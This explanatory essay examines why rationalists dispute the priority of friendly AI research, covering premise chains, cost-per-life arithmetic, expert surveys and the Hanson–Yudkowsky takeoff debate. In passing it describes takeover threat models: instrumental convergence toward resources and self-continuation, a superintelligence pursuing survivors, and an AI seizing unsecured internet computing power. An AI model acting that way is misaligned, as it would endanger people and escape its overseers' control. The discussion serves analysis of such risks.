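# Why the importance of friendly AI research is disputed within the rationalist community

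## What is claimed for friendly AI research?

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a highly capable AI that reliably acts for human benefit, and friendly AI research is the search for ways to build one. Such an AI must stay safe and useful even after it becomes far more capable than its makers, but it need not be pleasant to talk to. Since the 2000s, Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and human reasoning, and others have argued that this research is among the best uses of money and talent. Much of the sharpest criticism of this claim has come from people who read the same blogs and share most of their assumptions.

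The rationalist community is the movement around the blogs Overcoming Bias (begun in 2006), LessWrong (created by Yudkowsky in 2009) and Slate Star Codex (begun in 2013 and called Astral Codex Ten since 2021). Its members want to hold accurate beliefs and act effectively on them, and they rely heavily on probability theory and the psychology of bias. The movement overlaps with effective altruism, whose adherents use evidence and reason to work out how to help others as much as possible. Because of this overlap, people who call AI dangerous are expected to estimate, in numbers, whether research on it does more good than buying mosquito nets, a comparison they could leave out elsewhere.

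The Singularity Institute was at the centre of the dispute. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to speed up AI development, which would now count as capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer). He then came to fear that future systems could endanger humanity, and from 2005 the institute concentrated on identifying and managing the risks. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI did more than any other organisation to promote friendly AI research, but in 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities instead. It now calls for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, though it continues some technical work.

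The term "alignment" mostly replaced "friendly AI" during the 2010s, and the 2017 version of MIRI's technical agenda had "aligning machine intelligence with human interests" in its title. The newer term is much broader, covering the whole problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend. Yudkowsky had in mind a machine that would largely control the future and carry humanity's values into it. He proposed that those values should be our "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. An alignment researcher today may be trying to get a chatbot to follow instructions honestly, and may have no opinion about that future. So an objection to the mathematical programme of 2012 may not apply to today's experiments, and success with a chatbot may be little evidence of progress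 on the problem Yudkowsky set.

### The chain of premises

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell published a critique of the Singularity Institute as a place to give money. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, replied at length. His reply is still a good statement of the case, partly because he wrote it for a broad audience and partly because he conceded a lot. With the steps that he took for granted written in, the argument goes like this:

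1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, will come.
2. It may become, or lead to, a superintelligence: an AI far more capable than any human, or than humanity together, at nearly every intellectual task.
3. The goals of such an AI will not, by default, be ours.
4. The result would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.
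5. Research can lower the chance of this.
6. No other use of the same resources does more good.

Muehlhauser expected powerful machines largely for economic reasons. People can copy and modify a machine intelligence in ways they cannot copy or modify a worker, so he expected machines to eventually do most tasks even if they had no other advantage. He said the institute's case did not depend on a fast takeoff, although many readers thought it did. A fast takeoff would take AI from roughly human level to superintelligence in days to months, while a slow one would take years or more. He did think a rapid change was possible, and one of his reasons did not require a self-improving machine. The hardware for AGI might exist long before the software, and once somebody wrote the software, one AI could become ten billion as fast as a file can be copied.

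The premise about goals rests on two ideas. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents (AIs that choose and carry out actions to reach a goal) will seek many of the same means even when their final goals are very different. These means include resources and their own continued operation, which help achieve nearly any goal. Together, the two ideas describe how an AI could destroy people without malice. In a much-repeated line from 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that people are made of atoms the AI may have another use for.

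These ideas do not establish that any AI that people actually build will have a harmful goal. Orthogonality means that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily work out what is right and do it, so it could have bad goals. Showing that it will have them by default takes a further argument about how builders give machines their goals. For this step, Muehlhauser argued that humans would dislike most possible futures and that it is very hard to make an autonomous system do exactly what you want. He also held that Karnofsky's alternative, a tool AI that works out and displays answers or plans for people to use but does not act on them, would need the same safety experts.

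Muehlhauser gave two reasons for putting this risk before other risks to humanity. First, a war or an engineered virus that killed billions would probably still leave survivors in bunkers and remote places, whereas a superintelligence that saw humans as a threat could go looking for them. Second, success would bring a greater benefit. If humanity gets through the dangers of synthetic biology, it has perhaps a few decades until the next dangerous technology, but if it builds a friendly superintelligence, it may have a protector against all the other dangers. This second reason makes success more valuable than averting a single disaster, but it doesn't show that a donor can help to achieve it, which was one of Karnofsky's complaints.

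Muehlhauser defined the research broadly to include studying how serious the risk is, engineering goal-directed systems safely, finding ways to limit and control machines, changing the order in which technologies arrive, and solving coordination problems between developers. He wanted it to start at once because some of the mathematics might take a long time, because companies had strong incentives to build AI and weak ones to protect the rest of the world from it, and because hardly anyone was doing the work. He acknowledged that although the human brain proves that general intelligence is possible, nothing comparable proves that an agent can stably pursue a given set of preferences about the world. A harder problem makes catastrophe more likely, but it also means that a given sum of money will probably remove less of the risk.

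Muehlhauser limited the final premise, about priority, to people who care enough about both present and future humans that, on reflection, they would put preventing a plausible existential catastrophe above everything else. He also distinguished the mission from the institute, saying that if somebody set up a more effective and equally flexible organisation, the institute should probably fold and send its donors there. He rejected the suggestion that the work was a bet on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff, writing that the institute's people thought the probability of a large impact was not tiny.

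### Putting numbers on it

Anna Salamon of the institute closed its 2009 Singularity Summit with a talk called "How much it matters to know what matters: A back-of-the-envelope calculation", which The New Atlantis covered at the time. She estimated that every $100 of funding would save about 800 lives, but warned her listeners not to trust the figure too much. On LessWrong, one reader answered that a rough calculation with such a result is probably wrong. Another converted the estimate, which works out to eight lives per dollar, into a one-in-a-billion chance per dollar of preventing human extinction. Doubling the institute's budget for a year would then have something like a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing extinction, which this reader did not find obviously crazy. Nobody has reliable intuitions about either figure, and the same estimate that sounds absurd as a number of lives sounds almost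 modest as a probability.

It is more useful to separate the inputs:

expected benefit per dollar = (probability of catastrophe × share of that probability removed × value at stake) ÷ cost

The probability of catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of four premises, about AGI, its power, its goals and the resulting catastrophe. Each is conditional on those before it, so modest disagreements compound. In a purely illustrative case, one person gives the premises 90%, 70%, 40% and 40% and arrives at about 10%, while another gives them 60%, 40%, 20% and 20% and arrives at about 1%. Two people can thus differ tenfold about the risk without either finding any single step absurd.

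As another illustration, suppose $100 million is spent on research, and count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% and the research removes 1% of that risk, the chance of catastrophe falls by one in a thousand, which saves 8 million expected lives at $12.50 each. If the risk is 1% and the research removes 0.01% of it, the chance falls by one in a million, which saves 8,000 expected lives at $12,500 each. The table adds the other two combinations of these figures.

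| Cost per expected life saved | Research removes 1% of the risk | Research removes 0.01% of the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of catastrophe is 10% | $12.50 | $1,250 |
| Risk of catastrophe is 1% | $125 | $12,500 |

The obvious comparison is with the best-studied charities in global health. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, a page last updated in September 2025, the money that the evaluator directed in 2022–2024 saved a life for an average of about $3,500 through vitamin A supplements, $4,000 through seasonal malaria medicine, $4,500 through cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 through mosquito nets. Against those figures the optimistic research case is hundreds of times cheaper. The pessimistic case costs between two and four times as much. The two disputed inputs are enough to reverse the ranking, even with future generations left out entirely. (Counting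 them would raise the value at stake enormously, and some defenders of the research rely on that.)

In this example, malaria medicine comes out ahead only if both the risk and the share of it that research removes are at their lower values. The share matters more, because it varies by a factor of 100 between the columns, while the risk varies only by a factor of 10 between the rows. The research breaks even with GiveWell's charities if $100 million lowers the chance of catastrophe by somewhere between 2 and 4 in a million. On these numbers, a donor should worry at least as much about whether the research accomplishes anything as about the probability of doom, which public argument tends to focus on.

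The two kinds of estimate should be compared with caution. GiveWell rates the evidence for three of its four programmes as "exceptionally strong" and for vitamin A as "very strong", based on studies that counted what happened to children. Nobody can run a trial to measure the share of an existential risk that a grant removes, so that figure is somebody's judgement. A large grant for nets saves a fairly predictable number of people, whereas the research grant in the optimistic case has 999 chances in 1,000 of making no difference to whether catastrophe happens. Counting lives rather than years of life gained favours the research somewhat, because GiveWell's programmes mostly protect young children, while the 8 billion include people of all ages.

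The formula, as used above, gives an average over the whole $100 million, but a donor needs the marginal value, which is the good done by the next unit of money or labour rather than the importance of the whole problem. *The One Comment All The Real Effective Altruists Had About “The Altruists”*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, makes a related point about a television drama in which a character claims that one dollar can save a life. People spend tens of billions of dollars on effective charity, so they should have used up any chances that cheap long ago. A price of $12.50 should raise the same suspicion. The best answer is that donors use up cheap opportunities only where they look for them and can recognise them, and in 2012 Muehlhauser could name just two organisations that worked most directly on AI risk. This answer becomes weaker as more money goes into the field.

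Large donors can still fund the alternative. GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million in the year to January 2026 and expects its grants for 2026 to approach or exceed $1 billion. It estimates that the past year's grants will save 86,000 lives, counting only those mainly intended to reduce deaths. GiveWell could therefore plausibly direct a hypothetical $100 million for AI research to something else.

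Most people can now work on AI risk or give to it without holding the priority claim in its full 2012 form. In *Giving Tuesday*, the blogger Zvi (2026) writes that AI has to be his central focus but that "other things matter too", and he spends much of the post appealing for $650,000 for Balsa Research, which wants to reform an American shipping law. One can also accept that the risk is real and still reject the priority claim outright. A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, but someone who accepts that estimate and thinks $100 million of research would remove only a ten-thousandth of the danger should conclude that the money is better spent on vitamin A supplements.

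## How divided is the community, and what does its opinion prove?

A donor who cannot judge the probability of catastrophe may rely on what informed people think. LessWrong has surveyed its readers on and off since 2009, and several researchers have polled people who work on AI risk. The readers were much less united about AI than the site's reputation suggests. Most of the professionals think the risk is large, but they disagree widely about how large, and few name technical research as the field that most needs more resources.

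### Readers of LessWrong

Scott Alexander, the blogger behind Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten, ran the early surveys. In *2011 Survey Results* he reported the answers of 1,090 people on a site founded by Yudkowsky, who was best known for warning about unfriendly AI. Only 16.5% of them picked it from a list of possible disasters. Slightly more (17.8%) picked an engineered pandemic, while 13.9% picked nuclear war and 8.2% a natural pandemic.

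Respondents had to choose the disaster most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100, which is a narrower question than what worried them most. As one commenter pointed out, a person could think AI half as likely as nuclear war but a thousand times worse, and would still have to answer "nuclear war". The deadline also mattered, because the median respondent didn't expect the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world, until 2080. A quarter of those who gave a date put it in 2150 or later. Another reader remarked that the result looked bad for the Singularity Institute, and somebody replied that if 83.5% had chosen AI, people would have called it groupthink. The reply is fair, since a critic can use almost any result from a survey of this kind.

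Unfriendly AI fell to third place in 2012, when 13.5% of 1,195 respondents chose it, behind an engineered pandemic (23%) and environmental collapse (14.5%). One commenter split an early survey by profession and found that 14.4% of the people in computing had chosen unfriendly AI, while 23.7% had chosen an engineered pandemic, so AI was not a special fear of programmers.

Participation in the LessWrong survey peaked at 3,083 in 2016, fell to 61 in 2020 and recovered to 558 in 2023. By then posts about AI alignment dominated the site, and the organiser asked whether this had been good for the world, on a scale from 1 (no) to 10 (yes). The 452 people who answered gave a mean of 6.7 and a median of 7. About three quarters chose 6 or more, and one in eight chose 3 or less. When asked to write in the best and worst things about LessWrong, respondents often gave "AI content" as an answer to both.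 These results show moderate approval, but readers whom the change had driven away were presumably less likely to take the survey.

The median predicted date for the singularity was 2067 in the 2009 survey, 2080 in 2011 and 2040 in 2023. The 2023 figure for catastrophic risk is too doubtful to show whether fear of catastrophe rose as well. In 2011 Alexander asked for the probability that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe killing more than 90% of people, and the median answer was 80%, which implies a 20% chance of disaster. The 2023 results give a median of 65% under the label "Global Catastrophic Risk". Read literally, this means the perceived danger had more than tripled. However, the questionnaire a year later asked for the probability that the human race "will NOT make it to 2100 without any catastrophe" of that size, and a respondent asked the organiser to rephrase the question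 without its two negations. If the 2023 question had the same form, some people probably answered the opposite of what they meant.

All these surveys also cover only one part of the movement. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* had 5,975 participants, more than ten times as many as the 2023 LessWrong survey.

### People who work on the risk

Specialists were already concerned about AI in 2008, though less than they later became. For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants at an Oxford conference on such risks for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median estimate for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI was 5%, tied for highest with weapons based on molecular nanotechnology and ahead of all wars combined (4%) and the worst engineered pandemic (2%). The nanotechnology figure suggests caution about such rankings,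 because only 4.2% of respondents to the LessWrong survey three years later chose nanotechnology as the most likely disaster, which put it near the bottom of their list.

The most carefully worded of these surveys is Rob Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and two university centres, and 44 replied. The first question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. The second asked how likely the same loss was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% for the first and 30% for the second, with means of about 30% and 40%.

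Bensinger separated the questions because someone might expect AI systems to go wrong even after a huge research effort. To make "enough" concrete, he invited respondents to imagine ten thousand top researchers, running as software copies of human brains, working on safety for two hundred subjective years before AGI arrived. His research question therefore comes closer than most to measuring whether people think research can help. One respondent gave 20% for too little research and 90% for misbehaving systems, explaining that enough technical research was necessary but not sufficient. Another gave 10% and 12%, because the builders of AGI might ignore what the researchers told them. But the imagined effort amounts to two million researcher-years, so a person could answer 20% to the research question and still think that the next $100 million in grants would change almost nothing.

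Answers also varied widely around the medians. One respondent put both probabilities at about 2%, and another put them at 98% and 96%. In 2017 Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign more than 10% to a claim much like his research question. Of the 19 respondents who named one of those organisations and did technical or strategic research, 11 (58%) gave a probability above 10%. He published the failed prediction and suggested that the field had partly changed since 2017. He also warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied, and that his job at MIRI might have affected what they wrote.

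In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of people who work on risks to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Disempowerment accounts for some of the probability in these answers. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose control, which the respondent thought need not make the future bad.

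The organisers then asked where the community should direct more or fewer resources "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI takeover by misaligned systems, the danger that gave rise to friendly AI research, scored −0.14. People using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78. Attendees could also name up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% named technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14 options, behind fields including advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States.

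An attendee can think misaligned AI is very dangerous and, without contradiction, want additional money to go elsewhere, if plenty of people already work on the problem or the work no longer produces much. The lean towards fewer resources was slight, though, and came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more resources.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular cluster of views, given them memos by prominent members of that cluster, and then presented their answers as the opinion of the field's leaders. He guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The organiser replied that many attendees probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes soon determined which memos became prominent. Another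 critic listed groups with different outlooks, including MIRI, the campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought that about half the listed groups were decently represented.

The same commenter also found the question about resources confusing. Some people may have voted for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget and voted for less of one thing to free up resources for the rest. A score as close to zero as −0.14 is therefore weak evidence. The low ranking of technical research is harder to dismiss because everyone had the same three choices, although it also depends on who took part.

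Surveys of AI researchers in general give lower figures. AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly polled people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals, discusses its 2023 survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The median answer to both of its sets of questions about extinction was 5%. The group calculated that even if the respondents who dropped out before the end had all been among the least concerned, both medians would still have been 5%. (This does not deal with people who never started the survey.)

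| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Participants in a conference on catastrophic risks | Extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100 | 5% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | A drastically worse future because AI systems do not do what their deployers intended | 30% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Researchers who publish at leading AI venues | Questions about AI and human extinction | 5% |
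| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 people attending | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The rows cover different outcomes, so a ratio between any two is only a rough guide. Bensinger's post also appears on the Effective Altruism Forum, as *Existential risk from AI survey results*. A commenter there who had collected many such estimates found Bensinger's figures notably higher than those of the philosophers Joseph Carlsmith and Toby Ord, but added that Carlsmith had considered only the years before 2070 and one type of scenario.

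### Agreement as evidence

Self-selection could produce the higher figures without anybody reasoning badly. Suppose that 1,000 people study the arguments, and 50 of them conclude that the risk is 25% while the other 950 conclude that it is 1%. If only the 50 go to work on the problem, a survey of the field will find a median of 25%, whether they were right or wrong. The surveys also draw on small populations. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, run in August 2020, approached 135 people at the leading safety and governance organisations and a few independents, and 75 replied.

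An older survey shows the same pattern. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people with various claims to expertise in 2012–2014. Those in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while those in ordinary technical AI research put it at around 7%. But the gap could also arise because people who spend longer on the question find more to worry about. AI researchers are a self-selected group too, since anyone who thought the work had a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe would have a good reason to choose another career. An outsider should probably treat the safety field's median as too high, but be less sure than critics often are that 5% is the neutral figure.

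Deference matters because agreement is strong evidence only if people reached their views separately. Suppose the odds on a claim start at 1 to 100, and each informed person's independent endorsement doubles them. Endorsements from ten people who worked it out independently would raise the odds to about 10 to 1. If all ten took the claim from the same essay, the odds would rise only to 1 to 50, because their endorsements amount to one opinion.

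A commenter on LessWrong's *2011 Survey Results* combined respondents' reading of the Sequences (Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning), time on the site and points earned there into a measure of attachment to the community. Among 822 respondents, those more attached were more likely to name unfriendly AI as the most likely disaster, expected the singularity sooner and were more pessimistic about reaching 2100 without a catastrophe. This could be because they understood the arguments better or because they had absorbed the community's opinion, and the correlation doesn't show which.

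Quantum mechanics gives a better test. Yudkowsky had argued at length for the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event actually happens. In both 2011 and 2012, people who had been in the community longer gave it higher probabilities. In 2012 Alexander also compared people who could solve the Schrödinger equation, the central equation of the subject, with those who could not. Those who could gave many-worlds an average probability of 54.3%, and the others gave it 51.3%, a gap that could easily be chance. Belief in Yudkowsky's position thus rose with time spent in his community but hardly at all with a relevant technical skill, which looks like deference.

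Yudkowsky recommends cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Yet in 2011 the more attached members thought revival less likely than newcomers did, even though more of them had signed up or were considering it. This difference in estimates was absent in 2012. People in the community evidently do defer, but they do not adopt every opinion of its founder, and in 2012 most of them still thought some other disaster more likely than AI.

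Pay became a possible source of bias more recently. In 2011 only 3.9% of respondents were involved in AI, compared with 15.6% who worked in or studied it in 2023. In 2012 at least three quarters of the people who answered a question about donations had given nothing in the past year to the Singularity Institute or its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. So a salary was seldom the reason some of these early respondents feared AI, and few had given money to support that belief. Pay could bias the professionals of 2021 and 2026, because an organisation that exists to reduce a risk would struggle to raise money if its staff said the risk was small.

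Incentives of this kind should make people exaggerate the importance of their own work in particular, which is one reason the 2026 summit's results matter. Attendees who were simply defending a budget for technical safety research would be unlikely to have ranked it tenth. This evidence would be stronger if the results showed how many attendees did technical work. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top, and people who run organisations in those fields also have budgets to defend.

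### Motives on both sides

The bluntest version of the suspicion is that the community is an apocalyptic movement. Such movements have typically had a compelling teacher and a small group of followers who believe that they understand what everyone else has missed and that the approaching end gives their lives unusual importance. The Millerites in the United States, for example, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Rationalists know the comparison well. When Alexander asked for descriptions of LessWrong in 2012, one respondent offered "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter". The last part refers to Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which had introduced more than a fifth of that year's respondents to the site.

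The long record of failed prophecies justifies a low starting probability for any new one. It cannot justify a probability of almost zero, partly because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. The starting probability also depends largely on the comparison chosen, since scientists' warnings about dangerous technologies seem to have a much better record than religious prophecies. The opinions in the surveys don't fit the stereotype very well. The typical respondent in 2011 gave humanity an 80% chance of avoiding a catastrophe on the scale described, and the 2021 professionals' estimates of the danger differed almost fiftyfold. Critics also say that the case for AI risk is unfalsifiable, but that is an objection to the argument, and whether it is correct doesn't depend on who believes the argument.

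Believers can also explain their critics' views cynically. In August 2012, shortly after another writer had offered a cynical explanation of why rationalists worried about friendly AI, Wei Dai published *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*. Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, observed that critics of the Singularity Institute's plan agreed on little else. Some wanted to work on computer security or better institutions. Others wanted to work on uploading human minds, enhancing human intelligence or building AI that would not act on its own, and still others wanted everyone to stop worrying. Since ideal reasoners should not disagree like this, he concluded that most of the critics were probably reasoning badly.

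He used himself as the example. He had favoured uploading and intelligence enhancement, but he noticed that he tended to be optimistic about technologies he knew little about and to lose that optimism as he learned the details. He may have liked these alternatives to friendly AI because he had not yet studied them closely enough to see their flaws. He concluded that he could not trust the critics, himself included, and he did not think Yudkowsky and his colleagues were much better.

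Dai's observation weakens the critics' proposals more than their criticism. Ten people who propose ten different alternatives cannot all have found the best one, but they may all be right that the current approach will fail. The observation is still a useful corrective, because unflattering explanations are easy to find. Safety researchers and the engineers who build the systems both have salaries to protect. Some people may enjoy being among the few who foresaw the end of the world, and others may enjoy being the sensible ones who see through such predictions. If a motive can be found for every position, finding one for an opponent's position is no evidence that it is false.

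A motive can reduce the weight of testimony. If a researcher would have said "25%" whether or not the risk was real, a listener should keep their previous estimate, not lower it. A donor who discounts the professionals completely therefore returns to some other estimate, perhaps the AI researchers' 5%, which matters less than it sounds. In the earlier illustration, $100 million is spent on research. If that removes 0.01% of the risk, saving an expected life would cost $500 at a risk of 25% and $2,500 at 5%, which is still less than the $3,500 to $5,500 of GiveWell's charities. If it removes only 0.001% of the risk, the cost would be $5,000 at 25%, about the same as mosquito nets, and $25,000 at 5%.

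Suspicion about motives is a stronger objection to estimates of what share of the risk research removes than to arguments about whether AI will be dangerous. Anyone can check the premises of those arguments without caring who wrote them. But judging how much a research programme achieves takes close knowledge of the work, and most people who have that knowledge earn their living from it.

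## Will AI become overwhelmingly powerful too fast to correct?

People usually make a technology safe by trial and error. Early boilers and aircraft failed often, and engineers learned from the failures. If AI improves gradually, and many companies and countries share in the progress, its makers can learn in the same way, by finding out why moderately capable systems misbehave and making the next ones better. A superintelligence that emerged from a single project within weeks would leave no time for this, and its makers would have to get its goals right without having seen anything like it.

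The speed of takeoff therefore affects both how likely a catastrophe is and how much of that risk early research removes. Suppose progress is slow enough for AI companies to discover nine tenths of the same safeguards on their own, in time to use them. A donor who pays for early research then adds only the remaining tenth. In the earlier illustration, the most optimistic cost per expected life saved would rise from $12.50 to $125, and the $1,250 estimate would rise to $12,500, well above the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's charities.

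Muehlhauser could reasonably deny that the danger depends on a fast takeoff, since gradual change can also end badly. But his argument for starting the research immediately is weaker if later researchers will have more money and real systems to study.

### The debate of 2008

The best-known argument about speed took place on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself to overwhelming power in a very short time. They debated again in person in June 2011, according to a LessWrong reference page with the same title as the book, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014.

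Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to keep its improvements secret and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. People use some tools to improve others, and these improvements can form loops, as when better computers help engineers design better computers. If the loops are short and strong, a whole set of tools can improve rapidly together. Hanson thought that such bursts usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

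He then described Douglas Engelbart, the computer scientist who had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team gave a famous demonstration of the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team working on tools for making tools. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools do not seem to have made its members radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He expected an AI project that cut itself off from that community to have the same trouble.

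Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was missing its most important part. Better software helped the engineers a little but left their brains, which did most of the work, unchanged. An AI that redesigned itself would improve the very thing doing the redesign. In the comments he called this factor "recursivity", meaning roughly how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for that competitor or changes its structure. He thought it explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart could not. Hanson wrote that he wasn't sure he understood the term, and he did not see why AIs should gain more from past successes than human teams with good tools do.

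Hanson and Yudkowsky did agree on many of the factors that determine how far the best competitor in a field pulls ahead of the others. Hanson wrote that the lead tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if winning once makes it easier to win again, and small if information leaks, competitors share standards, or they buy from one another. He pointed out that one form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, whereas the pioneers of farming and industry gained much smaller advantages, mainly because information leaked much more easily by then. Yudkowsky accepted all of Hanson's factors and added others, including the possibility that an AI might seize the poorly defended computing power on the internet and then defend it against other AIs.

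Hanson expected dramatic change but doubted that one project would race ahead while everyone else stood still. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents his view as gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each new technology making others possible. But in *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Hanson suggested that after the next such transition the world economy might double in months or even weeks. If a whole economy accelerates together, no single machine's values decide the future, and friendly AI research loses much of its special importance, although ordinary people may still be unable to keep up with the change.

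### What self-improvement would have to look like

A simple equation makes the disagreement more precise:

dI/dt = c·I^r

Here I is the AI's intelligence, dI/dt is the rate at which it improves, and c is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent r measures how much additional intelligence helps with further improvement. If r is 1, an AI that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast. It improves less than twice as fast if r is below 1, because the remaining improvements are harder to find, and more than twice as fast if r is above 1.

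In this model, each doubling of intelligence takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one. The table uses an assumed length of one year for the first doubling.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | What happens later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years | Growth keeps slowing down |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 14 years | Growth slows down gently |
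| 1 | The same | 10 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | Infinite after about 15 years |
| 2 | Half as long | Just under 2 years | Infinite after 2 years |

Hardly anyone expects the real process to reach infinity. Toby Ord, who discusses this family of models in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), expects something to stop it first. The table's middle rows are more troubling because they look so similar at the start. The first three doublings take 3.2 years with r at 0.9 and 2.8 years with r at 1.1. Nobody can measure intelligence well enough to tell those apart with confidence, even though growth fades in the first case and explodes in the second. Ord concludes more generally that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule it out unless one already knows the form of the equation.

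Ord also corrects the model in the sceptics' favour. In the equation, each improvement helps with the next one immediately, but in practice each cycle of improvement takes time. It might take seconds to redesign the software around a model, months to improve its main training run, and decades to replace the machines that print computer chips. Ord proves that if a cycle always takes at least some minimum time, growth can still be faster than exponential but cannot become infinite at a finite date. He finds it plausible that AI progress would accelerate as machines replaced people in the cycle, settle into a faster exponential, and eventually level off.

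This is little comfort to anyone worried about control. Even if automation made research only ten times faster, with no further acceleration, society would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

### Does each improvement make the next one harder?

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) in effect addresses the value of r. He called the central question "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking a mind gets back if it spends its thinking on building bigger, faster or better-designed minds. He wanted both sides to state their expected returns precisely enough for history to refute them.

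His main evidence was human evolution. Over a few million years our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size and their abilities grew enormously, although natural selection, a blind process, did not get any better at finding improvements. If each gain had been much harder to find than the last, progress should have stalled. He also argued that the history of computer hardware is a poor guide to self-improving AI, because the engineers' brains stayed the same. However, evolution is a single case, and people owe much of their power to knowledge accumulated over generations. An economist like Hanson would count that as evidence that progress comes from many contributors.

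*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, makes the most systematic case on the other side, and Riley Harris summarised it on the Effective Altruism Forum. The hypothesis is that AI will go on to become many times more intelligent than the most intelligent human within years or months at most. Thorstad thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to doubt it. Ideas get harder to find, as in computer chip research, where productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. AI progress requires several inputs, the slowest of which can hold back the rest, and it faces physical and financial limits. Better hardware also doesn't bring equally large gains in intelligence. Nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent between 1972 and 2022, although the number of transistors on the best chips grew by that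 factor.

Thorstad also examines the arguments for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers relied on the premise that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He defended this premise briefly, arguing for example that Alan Turing was a slightly better designer than the average person but that what he designed was vastly more important. Thorstad replies that this shows, at most, that the premise holds at some moments, whereas an explosion requires it to keep holding.

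The figure about chips supports him less than it seems to. Capacity doubled about every two years, or 21 to 22 times between 1971 and 2014. If research effort rose eighteenfold over that period, each doubling needed only about 14% more effort than the one before. Suppose that AI did the research and that each doubling of hardware also doubled the number of AI researchers. With each doubling, the workforce would grow by 100% and the difficulty by only 14%, so progress would speed up. Diminishing returns on this scale could therefore slow a human industry without stopping a self-improving one. This conclusion depends heavily on the supposition, however, because chipmaking also needs factories, experiments and money.

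*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), an economics paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, develops this reply. It finds that automating research can offset diminishing returns because advances in one research sector make others more productive, and because higher output pays for more research. One of Thorstad's critics on the forum made a similar point. Another participant answered that Thorstad had never presented diminishing returns as decisive, and on that reading his claim is about the burden of proof. A third objected that an AI able to do most jobs might make the economy grow very fast without being able to overpower anyone.

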